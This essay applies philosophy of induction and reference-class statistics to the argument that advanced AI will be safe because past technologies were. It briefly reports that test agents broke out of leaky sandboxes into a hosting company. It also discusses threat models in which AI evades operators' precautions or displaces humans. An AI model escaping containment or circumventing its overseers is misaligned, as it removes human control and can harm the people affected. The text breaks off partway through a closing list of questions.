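# Counting Safe Technologies or Explaining Their Safety: Two Ways to Infer Whether Advanced AI Will Be Safe

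## The argument from past technologies and the two ways to read it

The argument from past technologies is a common reason for optimism about artificial intelligence. People who make it reason that the world absorbed earlier inventions without ruin, even though those inventions frightened people, and so it will probably absorb AI too. The dispute is mostly about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most cognitive work and can act with little supervision. Investors, computer scientists and political scientists have all used the argument in public. Critics usually answer that AI is unlike any past invention. Both sides tend to leave out what connects the past cases to AI, though the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on that connection.

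### How its proponents put it

Marc Andreessen, an American investor and co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, gave a widely read version of this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society, and that AI is now doing the same. He also makes a different kind of claim, that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology" and has no goals of its own. Despite the essay's title, he grants that many new technologies led to bad outcomes, that a panic may contain a legitimate concern, and that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things.

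Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning (the neural-network technique behind current AI), reaches a similar conclusion but relies less on the list of past technologies. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that the printing press helped people with bad intentions spread misinformation, but that its benefits were so overwhelming that a society might want to live with such risks. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch and that, if it turns out not to be safe, "you just don't build it". He also likes to compare AI with the turbojet, which engineers eventually made reliable. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was still unworried after a run of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of control. In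 Seoul, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

With the rhetoric removed, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier powerful technologies were safe.
2. Advanced AI is a powerful technology.
3. Therefore advanced AI will probably be safe.

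Some writers count past alarms, rather than past technologies as this version of the argument does. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the current fear of AI with earlier predictions of doom. His examples include the forecast after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving towards a nuclear third world war. *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, from the newsletter Dossier, lists nine scares, from writing and the bicycle to television and the internet, and finds little reason to think AI will be the exception.

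False alarms are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Let D stand for "the technology is dangerous" and A for "people raise the alarm". Someone who hears the alarm should multiply the odds of D by P(A given D) / P(A given not-D). If every technology that matters sets off a panic, as Andreessen holds, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. So if panic is universal, that is a good reason to ignore the panic, but not a reason to think the technology is safe. Evidence of safety requires a safety record, which lists past technologies, or years of use of one technology, with the harms each did or did not cause. Dossier's nine cases include outcomes, so they also serve as a short safety record. Mueller's are mostly forecasts of war, and they mainly support distrust of forecasters.

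### One set of premises, two inferences

The two premises don't link one technology to the next, so anyone who draws the conclusion has to add that link. There are two ways to do this.

Enumerative induction infers that the next case will be like the past ones from the number of past cases alone. Read this way, the argument is that many powerful technologies have arrived without causing ruin, so the next one probably won't cause ruin either. Mechanism-based induction infers that the next case will be like the past ones because the causes that produced the past result are still at work. On this reading, something kept earlier technologies from causing the worst harm they could, such as people's control over them, and the same thing will restrain AI. Such a cause, or chain of causes, is called a safety mechanism.

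The difference is an old one in philosophy, and the standard illustration is Russell's chicken. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) starts with a belief that nobody doubts, that the sun will rise tomorrow. People justify it by saying that the sun always has risen. If pressed, they may cite the laws of motion, under which a rotating body such as the earth keeps rotating unless something outside interferes. The belief therefore has two supports, a count of past sunrises and a cause. Russell then observes that farm animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, yet the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life eventually wrings its neck.

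Russell's chicken was fed by the same man every morning until the day he killed it. Russell's principle of induction is that the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more probable it is that they will occur together again. The chicken applied this principle correctly, and its evidence that the man would feed it was strongest on the morning it died. Russell does not say why the man kept feeding it, but the reason would ordinarily be to fatten it for the table, in which case the feeding and the killing have the same cause. A chicken that knew this would have taken the same feedings as evidence that the man was going to kill it.

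The chicken story does not by itself refute counting. In *On Induction*, the chapter the story comes from, Russell insists that probability is always relative to the data one has. A man who has seen many white swans may argue soundly that all swans are probably white, and the existence of black swans does not show that he reasoned badly. New data would change the probability, for instance the fact that colour varies a good deal within many species. Critics of the argument about AI therefore need to offer new data that change the probability that the next technology will be safe. It isn't enough to say that it *might* be the exception, since that is true of any next case.

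Knowledge of causes also rests on past experience. Russell argues that our only reason to expect the laws of motion to hold tomorrow is that they have held until now. Reasoning from causes still has a modest advantage. The laws of motion have held in countless cases besides the sunrise, so there is far more evidence for them than for the sunrise alone. A person who knows them also knows what to watch for, such as a large body that could strike the earth and stop the sunrise without breaking any law of motion. Someone with only a tally of sunrises would have no reason to look out for such a body.

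The two inferences fail under different conditions. Enumerative induction fails when the new case differs from the old ones in a respect that mattered to the result, and it fails without warning, because the person counting never asked which respects mattered. Mechanism-based induction fails when the reasoner has picked the wrong cause, when the right cause is missing from the new case or too weak there, or when something new interferes with it. Neither failure implies the other. People were right to rely on the sunrise for millennia before anyone knew the laws of motion, and a causal explanation can be false while the count it was meant to improve on still predicts correctly.

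Andreessen's passage on jobs in the a16z essay uses both inferences. He starts by counting past cases. People have feared mass unemployment from machines for hundreds of years, and every major new technology has led to more jobs at higher wages. Then he gives a cause. Machines raise output per worker, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and producers hire to meet the new demand. When he imagines a reader objecting that AI might replace *all* human labour, the count doesn't help him, since no past technology did that, so he relies on the cause. He argues that prices would collapse, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would employ as many people and as much AI as they could. The weak point is the hiring step, because the objector doubts that producers would still hire people if a technology could do all the work. Andreessen may still be right, but the disagreement has moved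 from whether "this time is different" to a specific step in his explanation, which people can investigate.

The same news can matter differently on the two readings. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For someone who only counts ruinous technologies, this changes nothing, because the count is still zero. For someone who reasons from causes, the break-in is evidence about the control that Andreessen and LeCun both rely on. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their makers had asked, that the sandboxes (the sealed computing environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are entirely preventable. A critic can accept all of this and still worry, because the safety mechanism depends on competent operators, and here a leading developer ran the leaky sandbox. LeCun and this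 critic are both arguing about mechanisms, as are those who hold that AI is a "normal technology" that people will adopt slowly and keep under control.

### What "safe" means

A second gap in Premise 1 is the word "safe", which can mean that a technology did no serious harm, did more good than harm, or caused no catastrophe. A catastrophe is irreparable harm to a large share of humanity. Ordinary accidents and deaths, however many, count as harm but not as catastrophe. The three tests give different results for cars, coal and nuclear weapons.

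| | No serious harm | More good than harm | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | No: road crashes kill more than a million people a year | Most people would say yes | Yes |
| Coal | No: mine accidents, smoke, warming | Probably yes in the early industrial age, doubtful now | So far, with the effects on climate still building up |
| Nuclear weapons | No: two bombs killed more than 100,000 people | Disputed; it turns on whether they prevented a larger war | So far, with the danger still standing |

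The row for nuclear weapons is odd. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed fewer people than road crashes now kill in a year, yet hardly anyone thinks nuclear weapons are safer than cars. People fear the weapons because of an event that has not happened, which a table of past harm leaves out. The weapons may even do well on the middle test. Andreessen credits them with helping to end the Second World War and prevent a third, though that is hard to settle without knowing how the last eighty years would have gone if they had not existed.

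Proponents move between the three meanings, often without noticing. When LeCun says that a society might want to live with the risks of the printing press, he is weighing good against harm. He sees the limit of the comparison, telling TIME that for people who think the risk from AI is existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off", though he thinks that belief is a big jump to make. Dossier uses a different standard, remarking of the Kodak camera that photography "did not end civilization". The scare was about privacy, and nobody seriously feared that photography would end civilization, so Dossier is judging it by a standard for catastrophe that almost any invention would meet.

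Critics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that AI will be a catastrophe because many past technologies killed people. A record of harm is not a record of catastrophe, just as a record of net benefit does not prove that catastrophe cannot happen.

From here on, "safe" means without catastrophe. Andreessen opens by denying that AI will destroy the world, and catastrophe is the subject on which he and LeCun differ most sharply from the people they criticise. By this standard coal counts as safe so far, even though it has killed miners. Ordinary harm is still relevant as evidence, because how often a technology hurt people, and what they did about it, can help explain why nothing worse followed.

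### The questions an assessor has to answer

Someone who meets the argument, in an essay or across a dinner table, can test it by asking these questions in order.

1. **Which technologies are on the list, and who put them there?** A new case needs a reference class, the group of past cases from which one reads off a frequency. Dossier's list has bicycles and cameras on it and no weapons.
2. **Is safety projectable?** A property is projectable if its presence in observed cases gives reason to expect it in unobserved ones. Russell's remark on the colours of animals is a warning that some properties are poor candidates.
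3. **What kept the past technologies safe?** "People controlled them" is a start, but one has to say who controlled what, and by what means. If the argument rests on one favourite comparison, the printing press for example, it also has to be clear which features of that case produced its outcome.
4. **Are those causes present in advanced AI?** The ones that proponents most often name are human control, slow adoption, and failures that people notice and repair before worse ones come. Each needs its own check, because AI could keep one and lose another.
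5. **If a cause is weaker or missing, how much of the record still counts?** The answer need not be all or nothing.

The order matters. Someone who asks what made technologies safe before settling which technologies to look at will tend to find the cause that suits the examples they already have in mind. Someone who starts by asking whether AI has an off switch has assumed that off switches kept earlier technologies safe, which is plainly false for the printing press, at least.

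## Deciding which technologies to count

Anyone who counts safe technologies first has to decide which technologies to include, and different lists give very different answers for AI. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, in *The Theory of Probability* in the 1930s. To estimate the probability of a single event from past frequencies, we have to assign the event to a reference class, but any event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes can differ.

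Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. The lifetime risk for American women in general is about one in eight. Jolie belonged to both groups and to many others, such as women her age and film actors. Her doctors had good reasons to use the group with the mutation, because the mutation causes cancer and enough women carry it for the frequency to be stable. Choosing a group is much harder for AI, because there is no agreed cause and no large number of cases.

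In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class. On the classical account, a probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, so it depends on how one divides up the outcomes. On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and one set-up fits many descriptions (a coin toss, a toss by this machine, a toss by this machine at this speed), each with its own tendency. On the logical account, it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, which depends on the evidence one includes and the terms in which one states it. Subjectivists, who treat probability as degree of belief, face the problem when they ask people to match their beliefs to known frequencies, since they then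 have to say which frequencies.

Some versions of these accounts avoid the problem. A subjectivist can permit any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide their decisions. So he claims that the problem affects every account informative enough to be useful.

Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away once we recognize that every probability is conditional on something. The chance of catastrophe given that AI is an invention can differ from the chance given that AI is a potential weapon, without the two conflicting. But he concedes that this leaves open which probability a person should act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a 2023 article on medicine, follows him on this point, arguing that a doctor who reinterprets a patient's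 probability as a degree of belief still has to work out which facts should constrain that belief.

### The count for AI in four classes

The usual way to turn a count into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in s of n past cases, the rule gives a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) that it will happen in the next one. The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance θ of catastrophe, and that all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any evidence. After n cases without a catastrophe, each value of θ has a weight proportional to (1−θ)ⁿ, and the weighted average of θ is 1/(n+2). This amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one catastrophe and one safe case.

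| Reference class | Cases (n) | Catastrophes (s) | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable inventions | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| General-purpose technologies, long list | 24 | 0 | 4% |
| General-purpose technologies, strict list | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Technologies able to kill on a mass scale | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Arrivals of a more capable group of agents | 3 | 3 | 80% |

The figure of 1,000 notable inventions is just a round number. With 10,000 inventions, the probability falls to 0.01%. Someone could reach that count by dividing technologies more finely, such as by counting steam, diesel and electric locomotives separately, without learning anything new about danger.

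General-purpose technologies are a better-defined group. Economists use the term for technologies, such as electricity, that spread through the whole economy and make many other inventions possible. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Their later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, gives six characteristics that a general-purpose technology must have. It develops together with the technologies that support it, enables many further inventions, typically helps to transform society, has no close substitutes, has uses across most of the economy, and starts out crude. A felt-tip pen has many uses but doesn't qualify because many things can replace it. The review also says that the boundary is a matter of degree. The electronic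 computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but nobody can name the year in which it became one.

That vagueness affects the estimated probability. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asked why the list includes the wheel and the engine but not the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing, and found it odd that the screw was missing. Adding those four lowers the probability from 3.8% to 3.3%. Bekar and colleagues report that some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: steam, electrification and, less certainly, information technology. Counting three raises the probability to 20%. The estimate can therefore range from about 3% to 20% depending on which general-purpose technologies are counted, and the economists who drew up the lists were not arguing about safety.

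The obvious candidates for technologies that can kill on a mass scale are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Chemical weapons probably could not kill a large share of humanity, and excluding them raises the figure to 25%. Counting nuclear weapons as safe is also generous, because they could still cause a catastrophe.

The last class comes from people who think of advanced AI less as a tool than as a new kind of agent. Here a catastrophe means harm to the group that was there first, rather than to a large share of all humanity. The three cases in the table are the spread of modern humans into the lands of the Neanderthals, who died out, and the arrival of Europeans in the Americas and in Australia, where the existing peoples lost most of their population, largely to disease. These cases are all famous disasters. Adding Japan after 1853 and Siam, which both dealt with stronger Western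 powers and kept their independence, gives three catastrophes in five cases and an estimate of 57%. AI also differs from the newcomers in these cases, because none of them was built by the people it displaced and AI doesn't carry infectious diseases. Whether AI belongs in this class depends on whether it will pursue its own goals, and Andreessen denies that it will.

In the smaller classes, the answer depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, and hardly anyone believes that the first technology in history had an even chance of ruining humanity. A common alternative adds half an imaginary case on each side instead of a whole one. It gives 0.05% for the thousand inventions, 2% for the 24 technologies and 12.5% for a class of three safe cases. The choice of starting assumption changes the safe-case figures by a factor of about two, while the choice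 of class changes the result by a factor of 800.

Laplace thought that other evidence could be better than a count. After using the rule to calculate the odds of another sunrise, he added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

### Who picked the cases

A common objection to the optimists' lists is survivorship bias. People who argue that fears about technology are overblown tend to mention trains, printing and computers because those technologies turned out well. Dossier's list of nine scares seems to have been chosen this way. If an author includes only technologies that turned out to be harmless, the list will show no catastrophes however dangerous technology is in general. Such a list is no evidence either way, just as panic is no evidence if people panic about every technology.

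The objection is right about lists of that kind, but critics often support it with examples that don't help them. They point to airships, which passenger lines abandoned after fatal fires, or to pesticides and food additives that proved poisonous. These technologies caused harm but not catastrophe. Adding the airship to the 24 general-purpose technologies makes the record no catastrophes in 25 cases, which lowers the probability of catastrophe slightly, to 3.7%. The missing cases weaken the claim that warnings about new technologies are usually wrong, but not the narrower claim that new technologies don't cause catastrophes.

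A cleaner way to avoid the bias is to set the rule for membership before looking at outcomes. The 24 technologies do fairly well by this standard. Nobody chose them to make a point about AI, and Bekar and colleagues define the class by technical characteristics. They leave effects on the wider economy out of the definition so that they can study those effects without assuming them.

The definition still requires a technology to come into wide use, which excludes any that did terrible damage early on or that governments suppressed because they feared it would. None of the 24 is primarily a weapon. Nuclear energy is also missing, although the economist Vernon Ruttan counted it among the six general-purpose technologies in his 2006 book on military procurement.

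One of the 24 technologies may also have caused a catastrophe. The three-masted sailing ship, which is on the list, carried Europeans to the Americas, and by some estimates the epidemics, wars and enslavement that followed killed around a tenth of all the people then alive. Whether a tenth is "a large share of humanity" and how much of the harm to attribute to the ship are matters of judgement. But counting the ship gives one catastrophe in 24 cases, which doubles the probability for the next case to 8%.

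A more basic selection effect is that only survivors can do the counting. *Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay that collects replies to the charge of doom-mongering, points out that humanity can go extinct only once. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be around to add it to the list, so every list will show zero extinctions, however close earlier generations came.

This weakens the record as evidence about extinction, but the record still provides some. A technology that killed a third of humanity would have left survivors to record it, and no modern technology has done that. If technologies that can kill everyone would more often kill a large part of humanity than all of it, the absence of those lesser disasters is indirect evidence about extinction as well. The strength of that evidence depends on this assumption, which is harder to defend for advanced AI because some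 of the people who worry about AI expect a system to give little warning before it causes its worst harm, so they would not expect to see lesser disasters first.

Critics select cases too. In a passage he wrote for *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo sets aside religious prophecies and counts only warnings of doom that many relevant experts supported. Of the four he finds, he judges the Malthusian fear of overpopulation false and the other three (the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war) to be real threats that cooperation has so far averted or reduced. Petillo says that he worked from memory and that the judgements are partly subjective. A bigger problem is that "true but averted" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If we count only outcomes, none of the four warnings ended in catastrophe, and Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance that the next one will. If we accept Petillo's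 judgements, three of the four threats were real, and the rule gives a 67% chance that the next expert warning will be about a real threat, but this estimate depends on an explanation of why no catastrophe happened.

### Leaving every class

Defenders of the argument from past technologies object that a critic can always answer that AI is different from any class of technologies an optimist proposes. Electricity had no intelligence, weapons had human guards whom a clever enough system could fool, and past machines needed people to build them, whereas a future AI might build its own successors. Because the system in question does not exist yet, the critic can describe it however the argument requires, and no past frequency can refute the description. If no observation could count against the belief that AI is the exception, the belief isn't based on observations. This may also partly explain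 why people who agree about the facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

The complaint is fair against some critics, but it doesn't hold as a general rule. Any two cases differ, and people are often right to leave a broad class for a narrower one. Jolie's doctors in effect said that she was different from other women. This was reasonable because they named the difference, had grounds for thinking that it affected the outcome, and could test for it. A critic who wants to take AI out of a class should do the same. "AI will be far more intelligent" doesn't meet that standard as it stands. "AI agents can act for long periods without a person checking each step, so a mistake can spread before anyone notices" comes closer, because developers can observe how long agents run unsupervised and how often their mistakes go unnoticed.

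Optimists also exclude some technologies when it suits them. Many cite a long line of beneficial inventions but leave out nuclear bombs and nerve gas. They may have a reason, since people build weapons to do harm, but then they too are saying that some technologies differ in a way that matters.

Which technologies to count depends on the question. Electricity and computers are sensible cases for estimating how quickly firms will adopt AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI could take over all mental work, since neither was a candidate for doing so.

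Some critics try to support the claim that AI is different with their own count of technologies. *Memetic Judo #1* credits Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, with the idea of a technology's "blast radius", the most damage someone could do with it, on purpose or by mistake. A sword can do more damage than a club, an explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities. If the radius keeps growing, it will eventually cover the whole earth.

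This is enumerative induction too, but on a trend instead of a frequency. It exposes a weakness in Laplace's rule, which ignores order and would give the same answer if the atom bomb had come first and the plough last. But a rising maximum doesn't show that AI will be the technology that reaches the limit. It also describes what technologies *could* do, and nuclear arsenals have had a nearly global radius for decades without anyone using them that way. The trend isn't smooth either, because the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen a long way since the 1980s.

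### Which class to use

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Insurers do something like this when they sort customers by age and health. For AI, the narrowest large class is probably the AI systems that companies have already released. None of these thousands of systems has caused a catastrophe, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of catastrophe well under 0.1%. But most of them were far less capable than advanced AI, and capability is the feature in dispute. The class of advanced AI has no past cases, so the rule gives its starting value of 50%. Reichenbach's advice also doesn't help choose between classes that merely overlap. Biotechnology, for example, is both on the list of 24 and a means of making weapons, and neither class contains the other.

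Statistical tools offer limited help in choosing which technologies to count. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that they can greatly reduce the reference class problem for predictions about many individuals at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. An insurer with a million policies can try several ways of grouping customers and keep the one that best predicted the claims, but advanced AI is a single case. And if no technology on the list has caused a catastrophe, every way of grouping them fits the record equally well, so a method that favors simple groupings defaults to the broadest class.

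Another repair is to average over the classes. The figures for the four classes are 0.1%, 4%, 20% and 80%. Their plain average is 26%, and their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 5%. Without the arrivals of more capable agents, the plain average falls to 8%. The result depends heavily on the method and the weights, and the counts can't settle which to use. Averaging is still useful for showing how much a small weight can matter. If someone gives only a 5% weight to the idea that advanced AI is like the arrival of a more capable group, that class alone contributes 0.05 × 80%, or 4 percentage points, which is as much as the whole record of general-purpose technologies would suggest. To hold that the risk is around 0.1%, a person has to be almost certain that the comparison with arriving agents is wrong, and a list of inventions can't make them certain of that.

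Höltgen thinks no reference class is the correct one. Every probability comes from a method that picks out some features of a situation and ignores the rest, and a reference class is one way of picking them out. On this view, predictions should be calibrated, meaning that over a given set of events they add up to the number of events that actually occur. This works well for an insurer or a weather forecaster. But suppose a forecaster assigns a 0.1% chance of catastrophe to each of 1,001 inventions, and only AI ends in catastrophe. The predictions add up to 1.001, so they are almost perfectly calibrated, even though the forecaster gave AI only a 0.1% chance. People who ask about AI care about one particular event, but as Höltgen notes, calibration shows how many events will occur without showing which, and it is useful only if one cares about them equally.

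The broad class has more in its favor than critics usually allow. Counting every notable invention leaves less room to choose cases that suit a conclusion. The broad class is also the right one for someone who knows only that AI is a new invention, if one accepts Russell's view that probability is relative to the data one has. And it gives a sensible starting probability that evidence can then change. To reach a 10% probability that AI is dangerous, a person who starts from 0.1% needs evidence about 110 times likelier if AI is dangerous than if it is safe, while a person who starts from 4% needs evidence only about three times likelier. Someone who insists on the broad class is therefore asking for strong arguments before abandoning a long record, which is reasonable.

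Most members of the broad class, such as the zip and the tin opener, could never have caused a catastrophe, so their safety was never tested. If AI could cause one, it should be compared only with the few technologies that also could, and there are about three of those. Suppose that c is the chance that advanced AI has this capacity, and that the probability of catastrophe is 20% if it does and close to zero if it doesn't. The overall probability is then about 0.2 × c, or 2% if c is one in ten. Most people in this debate already have views about c, and those views will affect their estimates more than the thousand inventions will. Even if we count the whole broad class, its record is less reassuring over the long run, because by the same rule 1,000 safe inventions give only about an even chance (1,001 in 2,001) that the next 1,000 will all be safe.

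The most promising repair is to choose a class whose members share the cause of the outcome. *The propensity theory* (Synthese, 2007) claims to solve the reference class problem in a similar way, using a version of Judea Pearl's account of causality. Jolie's doctors took a simpler approach of this kind when they used her mutation to choose the class, since the mutation helps to cause the disease. For AI, such a class might be the technologies that people could switch off before the damage spread. This class could have many members and an excellent safety record, and the question would then be whether advanced AI belongs in it.

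This repair requires someone to know why technologies were safe before counting them. Sorting technologies by whether people could stop them already relies on a claim about the cause of their safety, and the count can only help to test that claim. The repair also assumes that a past record can support predictions about safety, which is not true of every property, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with his invented colour word "grue".

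## Testing whether safety can be projected to the next technology

Bread has nourished people for thousands of years, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* uses this example to introduce a doubt that the philosopher David Hume raised in 1739 about all such expectations. Logic can't justify them, because we can imagine without contradiction a loaf that looks the same but poisons whoever eats it. Experience can't justify them either, because arguing from their past success assumes that the future will be like the past, which is what needs to be shown. Hume's doubt applies to bread as much as to technology, so it gives no special reason to think that AI will be the exception. A critic who uses it to reject the optimists' argument should also doubt that the next loaf will be nourishing.

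Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, thought that nobody could meet Hume's demand, even for deductive logic. He thought people accept the rules of logic because the rules agree with inferences they already find convincing, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he replaced Hume's question with the question of why observed cases support some regularities and not others. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is one. The two inferences have the same form, but the claim about copper extends to pieces that nobody has tested, while being in the room has no bearing on whether a man is a third son.

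### Green, grue and safe

Goodman's invented colour shows that the trouble goes deeper than odd examples about rooms. It takes four steps.

1. Choose some future time t. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
2. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Because t is still to come, every one of them is also grue.
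3. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same number of supporting cases and no exceptions.
4. The two claims disagree about an emerald that someone first examines after t. On the first claim it will be green, and on the second it will be blue.

No emerald changes colour in this story. The claims differ only about stones that nobody has looked at yet.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word that depends on a time. Because the two languages are symmetrical in this way, we can't identify the better word from grammar or definitions alone.

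The safety record has the same problem. Every past technology was safe, but every past technology was also less capable than people. Capability here means skill at most cognitive work, since a pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic. The record therefore fits both the claim that all technologies are safe and the claim that technologies are safe if they are less capable than people, which leaves open what a more capable technology would do. It also fits the exact counterpart of grue, the stronger claim that technologies are safe if they are less capable than people and catastrophic if they are not. The three claims differ only in what they imply about advanced AI.

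Adding more safe technologies to the list doesn't change the relative odds of the three claims, because the record has a probability of 1 under each of them. A long list is strong evidence against some other claims. If every technology had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a run of 1,000 safe ones would have had a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A run of 24, the length of the list of general-purpose technologies, would have had a probability of 79%, so that list is only weak evidence against even a 1% risk. The record can therefore be strong evidence against a claim that past technologies were risky, but not against a claim that only the next one is. Laplace's rule avoids this problem only by assuming that the next technology has the same chance of catastrophe as the others, which is the point in dispute.

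This helps critics less than they might hope, because anyone can invent a claim that fits the record and predicts disaster, such as "safe only if invented before 2030", and such a claim gives nobody a reason to worry about AI. Capability is different because it could plausibly affect the outcome, whereas the date on which someone examines an emerald has no effect on its colour. A system that plans better than its operators might get round their precautions. Critics still need evidence that capability makes a difference.

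Goodman's own solution was to compare how often people have used words in past predictions. They have used "green" far more often than "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. When two claims fit the evidence so far equally well but conflict about new cases, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. A claim is projectable if it has supporting cases, no counterexamples and some cases left to test, and overrides every rival. By this rule the optimist seems to win, because people have been calling things safe for centuries, while the rival phrases are recent inventions.

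This solution is weak because it makes projectability depend on the language people have used. Past usage may explain why people prefer "green", but the colour of an unexamined emerald doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. Usage also helps the optimist less than it first appears, because people mostly predict safety within narrow groups, such as one drug or one model of aircraft. Drug regulators ask for trials of a new medicine rather than approving it because earlier medicines were safe. The habit of projecting safety is well entrenched, but not for projections from one invention to a very different one.

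### What makes a projection sound

Philosopher of science John Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that whether we can generalize from samples depends on facts about the things sampled. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists trust the inference about bismuth after measuring a few samples, but nobody should trust the one about wax. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

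Norton holds that every induction depends on a fact that licenses it within a limited domain, and that no general rule of induction works everywhere. His slogan is "All induction is local." A general rule that counting works only for uniform groups would be circular unless it mentioned particular facts, such as those about bismuth and wax, because "uniform" would otherwise mean "such that counting works". Even the facts that license an induction can have exceptions. Sulphur has several forms with different melting points, so Norton says only that elements are *generally* uniform.

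This approach helps in practice because it moves the risk of error from the rule to the fact, which people can investigate. The question of how reliable counting is in general has no clear answer, but chemists could investigate whether elements are uniform. Until the late eighteenth century, they had trouble knowing which properties to expect in every sample of a substance. Once they could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they could generalise confidently from a few samples. An optimist about AI who followed Norton would stop adding inventions to the list and name the fact that justifies the inference to AI, perhaps that people keep control of what they build, so that others could check it.

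Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, argued in 1965 that counting is never a sound form of inference in its own right. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, he held that inferring "all A's are B's" from "all observed A's are B's" is sound when the general claim best explains why the observed A's were B's. He also held that a person is entitled to this inference only if they can reject the rival explanations.

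Several explanations could each produce the same clean safety record. The way people develop technology may keep it safe. Most technologies may have lacked the power to cause a catastrophe, or a few may have had that power and people were lucky. Whoever drew up the list may also have left out harmful technologies. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect advanced AI to be safe, and only if people develop AI in the same way.

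Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how ad hoc it is as grounds for choosing between hypotheses, but he did not define these criteria or say how to weigh them. An optimist can therefore prefer "technologies are safe" because it is simple, while a critic prefers "they were too weak to do worse" because it is plausible, and both are following Harman. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Norton, 2016) treats this kind of inference as one more form that depends on background facts. The safety record fits that view well. Weakness explains very well why the tin opener never caused a catastrophe but cannot explain why the hydrogen bomb hasn't, and we know this from background facts about each. There may be no single best explanation of the whole list.

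The philosopher of science Richard Boyd asked which groupings can support induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. That definition would clearly exclude technologies. Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) gives a broader account, which can include social groupings. It describes a kind useful for induction as a cluster of properties that belong together because of how causes work in the world. People have to discover which properties these are and can't settle it by convention.

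Boyd traces the problem back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. If a substance behaves as it does because of its tiny parts, one sample gives reason to expect the same behaviour in others only if there is reason to think they have similar parts. When people group samples arbitrarily, they have no such reason and can't even make a sensible guess.

In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomed Boyd's idea of clusters but thought he had gone too far in treating human groupings as natural kinds. People change their behaviour in response to how others classify them, so the classification helps shape what it describes. Similarly, when people class a technology as dangerous, they guard it and license its users, and it may do less harm as a result. If everyone concluded from the record that technologies are safe and dropped their precautions, the record would be a poor guide to what happened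 next.

### Four questions to ask of a count

Norton, Harman and Boyd disagree about much, but together their views give a short test of whether a property can be projected from past cases to a new one.

1. Are the cases of one kind, so that the same causes give each of them the property?
2. Does the property belong to the kind, or to its surroundings?
3. Did the sample vary in the respect that now changes?
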